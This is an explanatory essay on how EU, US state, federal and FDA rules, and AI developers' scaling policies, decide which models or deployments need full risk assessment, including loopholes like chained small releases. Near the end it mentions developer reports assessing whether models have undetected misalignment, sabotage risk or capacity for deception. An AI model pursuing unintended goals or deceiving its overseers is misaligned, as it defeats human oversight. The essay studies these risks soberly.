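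The amendment does include an explicit category for new technology. A new annex assigns codes to different kinds of AI, and one code covers "emerging AI technologies", including AI agents. The codes record which outside assessors are competent to examine which systems. If an AI agent is already high-risk and needs an outside assessment, it gets an assessor with the right expertise, but the code doesn't make anything high-risk.

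### Computing power as a threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

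For a typical language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 200 billion parameters on the same text takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

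A developer can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so regulators can get a warning earlier than they would from any test of the finished model. More computing power has also tended to produce more capable models. When the threshold is close to the largest training runs in the world, a model that crosses it may well do things that no earlier model could.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it depends heavily on what developers report. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to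 be able to verify claims about computing and test results.

A common criticism is that the threshold is fixed while the technology advances. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ operations when it came out in 2023. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the largest run three years from now will use 64 times as much computing as the largest today. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. It also estimates that a moving threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year.

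The EU law's computing-power threshold would be a poor test of novelty, because most of the models it caught would not be new. A company that trains a GPT-4-sized model in 2028 will be repeating what many others have done. But the law is about systemic risk, and a familiar kind of model can still be dangerous. It is more useful to consider which duties suit which models. Some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, could become routine, while an unusual new model needs a much more open-ended assessment.

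The Commission can raise the threshold, which would reduce the false alarms but could miss more models that really are new. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, use better data, or let a model use more computing power on each answer after training. The computing used for training may then stay below 10²⁵ operations even though the model can do something its predecessors couldn't.

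Small changes to a large model present a similar problem. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Suppose training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a company uses 10²³ to train it to operate a web browser. That is about 0.3% of the original, far below a third, yet the model can now buy things and send messages instead of only writing text.

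### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states regulate the developers of the largest models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU threshold, so the EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but none of the three states would cover it.

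California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after its legislature rewrote it to resemble California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, find minor but meaningful differences between the two and consider their convergence more important. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as another close copy. SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until January 2028 to meet its requirements for safety frameworks and audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no American jurisdiction other than Illinois requires an independent audit of AI companies' safety practices.

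California's definition counts later training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people.

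In California, a developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. One company could use a percentage increase in computing, and another a jump in test scores. A developer understands its own updates better than a legislature does, and publishing the rule lets outsiders criticise it. But the developer has an incentive to set a high threshold, since changes below it require no new report.

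A model can be new under these laws even when its use is routine. A developer that releases a slightly better model for the same writing tasks has to publish a report, but if its customers start using last year's model to prescribe drugs, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish anything, because the model is the same. That omission makes sense for a law about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but the law can't replace a test for novel deployments.

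California has at least planned for its threshold to become outdated. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, though the legislature would have to adopt them. Other states may copy the general approach. The CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The federal government, however, has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

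### High-impact AI in federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-25-21, that defines "high-impact" AI among the systems federal agencies use. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health, safety or access to services. It can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

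The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. For these, an agency must test the AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Unlike the EU's list, this one is not exhaustive. Agencies must check every use against the general definition, so an unforeseen use can still count as high-impact.

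The agency that wants to use the AI makes the decision. It can conclude that a use on the list doesn't meet the definition, as long as it documents why. Its chief AI officer can also waive particular requirements in writing if meeting them would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. An agency knows far more about its own work than the budget office does, but it also saves time if it finds that a use is low-impact.

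The "principal basis" wording makes this test more sensitive to permissions than the EU's list. An AI summary that an official uses as one of ten documents may not be a principal basis for the decision, but it probably becomes one if the official begins to approve whatever it recommends. The agency would have to notice that change in habits, though, because the software has not changed.

The memo also lets an agency run a pilot without all the usual safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency limits its size and duration. This resembles the first step of staged oversight, but the main constraint on later growth is that the full requirements apply once the pilot ends.

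### The hospital's three uses

The imaginary hospital uses its language model for letters, message sorting and unsupervised prescription renewal. In the EU, letter drafting would almost certainly not be classed as high-risk, because it is not on the high-risk list and a clinician edits and signs each letter.

Message sorting is harder to classify. The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments and chatbots that judge the urgency of mental health crises. Scheduling medical appointments isn't on the high-risk list because it doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies. The hospital's inbox contains both urgent and trivial messages, so a supplier could call its sorter an "inbox organiser" and emphasise the trivial ones.

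If the sorter is on the list, the supplier might claim that ranking is only a preparatory task, since a nurse reads every message. That claim looks weak, because the ranking determines how long each patient waits, and judging urgency from someone's symptoms may well be profiling. If the software interprets symptoms clinically, it could instead be a medical device and be classed as high-risk through product law. The classification therefore depends heavily on how the supplier describes the software, not on how often the model makes mistakes.

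Medicine is not one of the list's eight areas, so a system that renews prescriptions would probably be classed as high-risk as a medical device, whether or not a doctor signs each renewal. If the supplier had the system assessed with doctors approving each renewal and later removed them, that would probably be a substantial modification, because human oversight is one of the requirements. But if the original assessment included the plan to remove them, the system might not need a new assessment.

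How a supplier packages its product can also affect its classification. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as making an entire system high-risk if one module has a listed use. If a supplier sells letter drafting and emergency triage as one product, the letter drafting could face the same requirements as the triage. The Commission would allow an exception only for components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

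Suppose the hospital belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs, so the federal test applies. Letter drafting would probably not be high-impact, since the clinician makes the medical decisions and checks the text. Message sorting looks like patient risk assessment, so the department would have to presume it is high-impact. The department might try to rebut that presumption by arguing that nurses make the real decisions. But with 5,000 messages a week, a nurse may not reach the bottom of the queue until the next day, so for a patient with chest pain, the ranking could be the most important decision.

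Prescription renewal is clearly high-impact, because the AI's output is the decision, though the department could still begin with a pilot that omitted some safeguards. The memo does not distinguish this use from familiar brain-scan software, which would also be high-impact. The EU would probably classify both as high-risk. Both tests treat prescription renewal strictly because it could hurt people, and would still do so if a thousand hospitals had already published their results.

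None of the three uses changes whether the hospital's model meets a threshold based on computing power, because training the model took the same number of operations whether it drafts letters or renews prescriptions.

| Test | What it measures | Novelty it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses | The purpose the provider declares | An unlisted use; new permissions for a listed one |
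| EU exemptions | How much the AI influences a decision | New kinds of error in a supporting task |
| EU "substantial modification" | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or purpose | A new setting or a much larger scale |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Computing used in training | New uses of an old model; new abilities in a small one |
| State threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Computing used in training | The same, including new abilities in models between the two thresholds |
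| California's "substantially modified" model | Changes that the developer considers large enough | New uses, settings and permissions for an unchanged model |
| US federal "high-impact" category | The AI's role in a decision and the effect on people | A first use with low stakes; a new model in a use already classed as high-impact |

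## Classifying by comparison with a system already assessed

A company can also classify a new system by comparing it with one already assessed. If the two are alike in the ways that matter, much of the evidence about the older system applies to the newer one. This comes closer to a test of novelty than a list of uses or a computing threshold, because the company has to name a predecessor and account for the differences. The EU allows such comparisons for the most powerful AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used them for medical devices since 1976, so medicine provides much more evidence about how they go wrong.

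### Which models can serve as a reference

Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the part about models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model above its computing threshold carries this risk. Companies have a good reason to sign the Code, because EU regulators will assume that a company following it is complying with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's duties for these models.

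Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must carry out a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every company has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and humans losing control of the model. Comparison with an older model can reduce this work, but only one risk at a time. A new model might be similar enough to the older one on biological weapons and still need a full assessment for cyberattacks.

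Under Appendix 2 of the chapter, an older model can be a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. Either it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
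3. There are no other reasonable grounds for thinking that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition lets a company use a reference that nobody has assessed under the Code. When the chapter came out, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Each developer can use its own model as a reference if that model meets the third condition.

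The developers had tested these models themselves, and the results were not always reassuring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies that want to follow the Code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template notes that Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4 because the model might already have reached the company's threshold for biological risk. A new model of similar ability would therefore be similarly safe only if it had safeguards at least as good.

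The exception for older models was probably unavoidable, because without it no company would have had a reference on the first day. It also matters less over time, because a model no more capable than the best models of mid-2025 is now well behind the leading ones. But the Code sets no date after which an unassessed model stops being a valid reference.

The second condition favours established developers. A company automatically meets it for models it built itself, and for any other model if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A start-up would struggle to meet it for a rival's closed model. It could instead compare its own model with one whose parameters anyone can download, but it might still know too little about how the original developer trained that model. Comparison could spare developers a good deal of work on models that cross the EU's computing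 threshold without being new, but most of the benefit would go to companies that already have an assessed model of their own.

### Comparing the new model with the reference

A new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it passes three further tests, which cover what could go wrong, how capable the model is, and any other known differences.

The company has to look for ways the new model could cause harm, and the model passes only if the company foresees none that are materially different from those of the reference model. Suppose the reference model could only answer questions about software flaws, while the new model can also operate a computer. Even if both know the same amount about hacking, someone could ask the new model to carry out the attack itself. The new model would fail because this is a materially different way to cause harm.

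The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date tests of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company can ignore a negligible margin of error, as well as "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

Finally, the company must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier. This condition could rule out a model that scores the same as its predecessor but agrees to more dangerous requests. Its weakness is that a company that investigates less will know of fewer differences. The Code partly compensates by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information, but it lets the company decide how wide that margin should be.

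Each comparison is between specific versions of systems. A developer may sell the same model with and without tools, or with different safeguards, and a favourable result for the chat version doesn't apply to the version that can run code. Permissions therefore matter more here than under the Act's computing threshold.

The Code treats a less capable model as safer, which makes sense if the worry is that somebody will use it to build a weapon. But less capable models usually cause more harm through mistakes. A hospital replacing the model that sorts its messages would want the new one to score at least as well as the old one, because a weaker model would probably misjudge urgent messages more often. That weaker model could qualify as similarly safe under the Code and still be worse for patients.

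### What the company no longer has to do

Outside evaluation is the biggest requirement a company can skip by finding its model similarly safe to one already assessed. Normally, both the company's staff and independent evaluators have to test a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomes this duty as an answer to the old worry about companies "grading their own homework". But the company itself decides whether its model is similarly safe, and if it decides that it is, no independent evaluator has to check that judgement.

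This could save a lot of time. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of how to look for evaluators, and suggests at least another 20 business days for most evaluations. If a company does one after the other, the search and the evaluation take at least eight weeks.

The status removes several other duties:

- The company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release.
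- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.
- It doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided the model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified.
- If all its models have the status, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework either.

METR interprets the status more generously in its template. The template would let the company run lighter evaluations, monitor the model less after release and simplify its reports, but only for the risks where it has established similarity. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code, which contains no general permission for weaker internal testing.

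A separate exemption covers the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft. A company need not follow them if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. The downloadable model doesn't need to have passed any assessment, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model either way.

The company still has to send the AI Office a report on a similarly safe model before release, or shortly afterwards if the Office agrees, and explain how the model meets every condition. Officials can then challenge a weak comparison, though it is less certain that they will. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting had endorsed a call for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit. The Office has at least begun questioning developers,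 sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The public is in a worse position than the officials because, without a published summary, people may never learn which reference system a company used or how close the scores were.

### Changes that bring back the scrutiny

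A model can become less similar to its reference if its developer trains it further, gives it new tools or lets it use more computing power on each answer. The Code therefore requires lighter tests, which can be automatic, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its framework. These points can depend on time, training, the number of people with access or what the model can do.

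METR's template suggests that a company test its model each time the model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubles. A training run that grew from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ effective operations would trigger six of these tests. The company would also test the model before giving it new tools, before letting more teams use it, and before using it to run important internal operations. The last test matters because, as AI Frontiers points out, the Code doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

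If a test gives a worrying result, the company has to look harder, and may have to repeat the full assessment. Measure 7.6 of the Code also requires an updated report whenever there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. It gives five examples:

- Something has happened that the company itself listed in the report as a reason to reconsider.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially.
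- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New findings suggest that the original tests were inaccurate, or much better tests have become available.

The deadline for updating the report depends on who caused the change. If a developer wants to add a web browser and doing so would undermine its case for accepting the risks, it must finish a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the new version. If customers find an unexpected use for the existing version, the developer only has to update the report within a reasonable time.

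To notice such a use, developers need to know what happens after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support this monitoring.

Under the example about use, the Code applies to an old model in a new role only if the change affects systemic risk. If the imaginary hospital began using its letter-drafting model to renew prescriptions, patients could be hurt, but the developer would probably have nothing to update because the change wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

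An older model can also lose its status as a safe reference. A company that relied on it then has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped. Suppose a company releases model B in January after comparing it with model A, and a serious incident in March shows that A is more dangerous than previously thought. B can keep its exemptions until September. But the company can't simply wait, because an incident involving a similar model is a reason to update B's report. If B's risks are unacceptable, the company has to restrict the model, withdraw it or make it safer, and it can't use the six months to delay.

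### Medical devices and their predecessors

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. FDA reviewers first check that both devices have the same intended use. If the technology differs, they ask whether the difference raises different questions about safety or effectiveness. If the difference doesn't, the manufacturer still has to show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

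An official makes this decision before the device goes on sale, whereas under the Code the company decides and then informs the AI Office. The FDA also starts with the use, while the Code starts with the model. Suppose the FDA treated the hospital's renewal system as a medical device. The supplier couldn't choose its letter-drafting tool as the predicate, even though the same model does both jobs, because renewing a drug and drafting a letter are different uses.

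Like the Code, the American system accepts references that nobody has reviewed, because devices already on sale when the law took effect in May 1976 can be predicates. The FDA reported in 2018 that nearly a fifth of the devices it was clearing relied on a predicate more than ten years old.

A device with no suitable predicate goes into the highest risk class by default, and its manufacturer usually has to run clinical trials and obtain full approval. In 1997 Congress created the "De Novo" route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. FDA reviewers assess such a device without comparing it to a predicate. If they accept it, they create a new class for it and write "special controls", which are requirements for every later device in the class. Other manufacturers can then use the first device as a predicate.

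IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist interpreting them, took this route in 2018. The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA cleared EyeArt, a rival product, through the 510(k) route in 2020.

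De Novo comes close to the two regimes in this reference. The FDA reviews the first device individually and produces a checklist from that review, and later devices have to meet the checklist and resemble the first. De Novo lacks staged growth, since a manufacturer can normally sell the device nationwide as soon as the FDA accepts it.

The De Novo route is also slower and more expensive. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days, compared with 90 for a 510(k), and charges more than six times as much. A manufacturer with a borderline device therefore has good reason to search for a predicate, even one the device only weakly resembles.

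### Approving changes in advance

AI developers may want to update a device several times a year, and a new 510(k) for each update would be impractical. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. After approval, it can make those changes without another submission.

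For example, a company that sells software for finding brain haemorrhages might plan to retrain it twice a year on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the haemorrhages in a fixed set of 2,000 scans, and the company to keep the old version if the new one fails. The plan wouldn't cover detecting tumours, because that would be a different use.

Such a plan makes a series of updates routine by defining acceptable results in advance. It works best for changes whose effects people can already measure.

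Congress added a safeguard to these plans by letting manufacturers use only the version from before the planned changes as a predicate for a new device. If a program goes through ten planned updates, the next product still has to resemble the version that the FDA reviewed. For updates made without a plan, FDA guidance similarly tells manufacturers to compare the updated device with the most recently cleared version, including the cumulative effect of any smaller changes since then.

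### Chains of predecessors and recalls

Those rules cover updates to a single product. Between products, the 510(k) route explicitly allows chains of comparison, in which device B can enter the market because it resembles A, and C because it resembles B. In theory this is harmless, because each device has to be at least as safe and effective as the one before.

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended directly from a device with no AI. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chain, especially in radiology. For example, software that looks for disease could descend from software that measures something on a scan.

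In such cases, a long record for the older device is weak evidence about the newer one. People may know exactly how an older viewing program fails without knowing how often a newer program overlooks a tumour. The manufacturer still has to supply performance data, but the resemblance between the devices helps determine how much the FDA asks for. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components, which is mildly reassuring, though many of the devices had been on sale for only a short time.

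In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at recalls more broadly by matching 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with its recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had 182 recalls between them. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. An FDA recall can be a correction, such as a software update, so most of these devices probably stayed in use.

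The early recalls suggest that some faults became visible only once hospitals were using the devices. A small first stage might have caught some of them with fewer patients exposed. The study didn't compare devices with longer and shorter chains of predecessors, so it doesn't show that weak predecessors were to blame.

The evidence from medical devices in general is more direct. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues studied 127 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and then had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. About 44% had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. In a separate comparison, new devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices based on other predicates.

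Part of that difference may come from the type of device, since some types are harder to make safely. But a new device that closely resembles a faulty one may well have the same fault. A recall doesn't normally disqualify a predicate, unless the FDA itself removed the device from the market or a court ruled against it. Devices cleared by comparison with a recalled one also keep their clearance. The EU Code is stricter in principle, because a model stops being a safe reference once there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and companies relying on it must then act.

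The best-known chain of such comparisons ends with an artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced it back through 95 devices over more than fifty years. The hip combined features of several ancestors, but it reached the market without a clinical trial of the combination. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Deployments that combine familiar elements in a new way pose a similar problem, because each element may have a track record while the combination has none.

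### Twelve small steps

AI models could drift in the same way, and much faster. Suppose a developer has a model that solves 40% of a set of 1,000 hacking exercises. Outside evaluators have tested it, and the developer has judged its risks acceptable. The developer treats a gain of up to two percentage points as minor, and then makes twelve releases, each scoring one point higher than the last.

| Model | Score | Gain over previous release | Gain over original |
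|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | – | – |
| Release 1 | 41% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Release 2 | 42% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Release 3 | 43% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Release 6 | 46% | 1 point | 6 points |
| Release 12 | 52% | 1 point | 12 points |

If the developer compares each release with the one before, all twelve pass. No outside evaluator has to test any of them, even though the last solves nearly a third more exercises than the original.

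If the developer compares every release with the original, only the first two pass. Release 3 has gained three points and needs a full assessment, as do all the releases after it. That makes ten full assessments for twelve small updates, and many would be false alarms. But once release 3 has been fully assessed, it can reasonably become the new reference. Releases 4 and 5 then pass, and release 6 needs the next assessment. Only releases 3, 6, 9 and 12 need full assessments, and no model is more than two points above one that outside evaluators have tested.

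A stricter rule about minor gains might not stop the drift, because of measurement error. On a test of 1,000 exercises, chance typically moves a score near 40% by about 1.5 points. If two models are tested on separate sets of exercises, the difference between their scores typically varies by about 2.2 points. A real gain of one point is too small to distinguish from chance, so a developer could honestly report "no significant increase" for twelve releases in a row. Comparing the last release with the original would make the total gain of twelve points obvious, since it is more than five times the typical error.

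The developer could reverse the burden of proof by requiring evidence that each release hasn't gained more than two points. That would take much larger tests. Even if two models got identical scores on 1,000 exercises each, the true difference could be about four points either way. Narrowing that uncertainty to two points would take about 4,600 exercises per model, or fewer if both models attempted the same ones. The Code's safety margin seems to support this approach, but tests that large would no longer be very quick.

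Medical researchers have the same problem with trials that show only that a new drug is "not much worse" than an existing one. They use the term "biocreep" for what can happen when each new drug becomes the standard for the next: small losses in effectiveness accumulate until the latest drug is no better than a placebo.

A developer that follows the rest of the Code could still notice, because it must define measurable levels of capability in advance and check each model against them. If the developer had decided to strengthen safeguards at a score of 50%, release 10 would reach that level whichever reference the developer used. But the developer would be relying on its own tests, and no outside evaluator would have tested a model since the original.

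### Whether the Code allows such a chain

The Code doesn't mention chains, and its wording supports two answers.

A developer could argue that they are allowed. Unless it was released before the chapter, a reference must have completed the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. The Code requires a full assessment before every release, including similarly safe ones, so Release 1 will have completed one and the AI Office will have its report. Appendix 2 does not require that outside evaluators have tested the reference, or that the reference qualified without a comparison of its own.

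The rule about lost references suggests the opposite. Under that rule, companies have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. If some parts were exempted or reduced, the model presumably hadn't completed the full assessment, so it couldn't be a reference for the next model. Release 2 would have to be compared with the original.

The second interpretation fits the Code better. The introduction to the Safety and Security chapter requires companies to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A chain that lets a model improve by twelve points without outside testing would defeat that purpose. This interpretation is still an inference from one phrase, though, and a developer close to a release date has an incentive to prefer the first.

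Officials could spot a chain by comparing successive reports, since each must justify the chosen reference and describe how the model differs from the developer's others. But a clearer rule would be more reliable than waiting for a small office to notice. The European Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The Office could propose that a model that qualified by comparison can't become a reference until its developer completes the parts the developer skipped. That would give the Code a fixed starting point, like the one Congress required for planned changes to medical devices.

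## How AI developers decide which releases get a full assessment

The EU's Code lets each company choose when to retest its models. Before the Code existed, the leading developers had already written their own rules into voluntary frameworks for preventing catastrophes. A developer that releases a model every few weeks can't study each one for months, so it needs a way to tell ordinary updates from models that need a full assessment.

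The first frameworks called for a full assessment once effective compute, the measure that METR's template also uses, had grown by a set multiple. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 required new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's, in 2024, was sixfold. If every release had raised effective compute by 50%, OpenAI would have had to test the second release, Anthropic the fourth and Google DeepMind the fifth. All three companies have since replaced these figures with written descriptions of the trigger.

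### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic set out its numerical rule in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. Staff first made a quick preliminary assessment. A model then needed a comprehensive one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. That meant meeting at least one of two conditions:

- On automated tests in risky fields, the model had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or more.
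- Six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and other ways of drawing out its abilities had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the employee in charge of the policy could order it anyway.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, not with the previous release. This rule would have stopped twelve small updates from adding up to a large change without a full assessment.

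The six-month condition accounted for gains made after a release, as people find better prompts and build software that helps a model work through long tasks. Anthropic had no way to measure the combined effect of these gains, so it used elapsed time instead. An existing model could therefore need a new assessment just because people had had time to learn what it could do.

A small improvement can also matter if the previous model was just below a danger threshold. In that case, the employee in charge could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

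In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to catastrophe and test whether the model had the skills they required. It tested versions without safety training, because an attacker might get around that training or steal the model. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If it couldn't show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

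When AI developers test on a precise schedule, a late test is easy to spot, but a weak test done on time is much harder to notice. Until October 2024, Anthropic's interval was three months, and its policy page records that it once finished its evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought it had probably not badly underestimated its models.

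By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Under that promise, Anthropic was already deciding which models needed a report by comparing them with a named model instead of using the multiple of computing power.

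### Reports on a schedule

Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each release. The report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use if they could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

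Two events require Anthropic to write a separate analysis between reports. The first is releasing a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" in either case.

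A less remarkable model may not appear in a Risk Report for months. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 31 January that covers the models available on 1 January. A model released on 2 January might not appear in one until the end of July. It would probably still have a system card, which developers usually publish with a new model to describe its tests and known risks.

Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, as long as it justifies the grouping. For the industry as a whole, it suggests that a developer could provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of repeating it at every release. This is close to a routine class, in which the first careful assessment largely covers later members.

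Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on this kind of reasoning. It argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely that the new ones have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, the record of earlier models would be poor evidence when Anthropic most needed good evidence.

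The new system has advantages. Staff have longer to do each analysis, and they can consider a group of models together, including some that never reach the public. One of the new thresholds also depends on how people use a model. It applies when organisations rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and deception. A model could therefore reach this threshold when organisations give it more access, even if its test scores stay the same.

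Anthropic no longer has a rule that someone could show it had broken. Outsiders could never calculate effective compute themselves, but an employee or auditor could compare a result with the fourfold limit. Anthropic now commissions a review of its procedures about once a year. A reviewer can easily establish that a report came out after seven months, but will find it harder to prove that a model was "significantly more capable" if the company had decided it wasn't.

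The reference point for judging new models can also move more easily. A system card can count as a public analysis, so if every release has one that covers the relevant risks, Anthropic can compare each new model with the release just before it. Twelve small improvements in a row might then never require a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports partly make up for this, since all twelve models would still appear in one within months if they stayed on the market.

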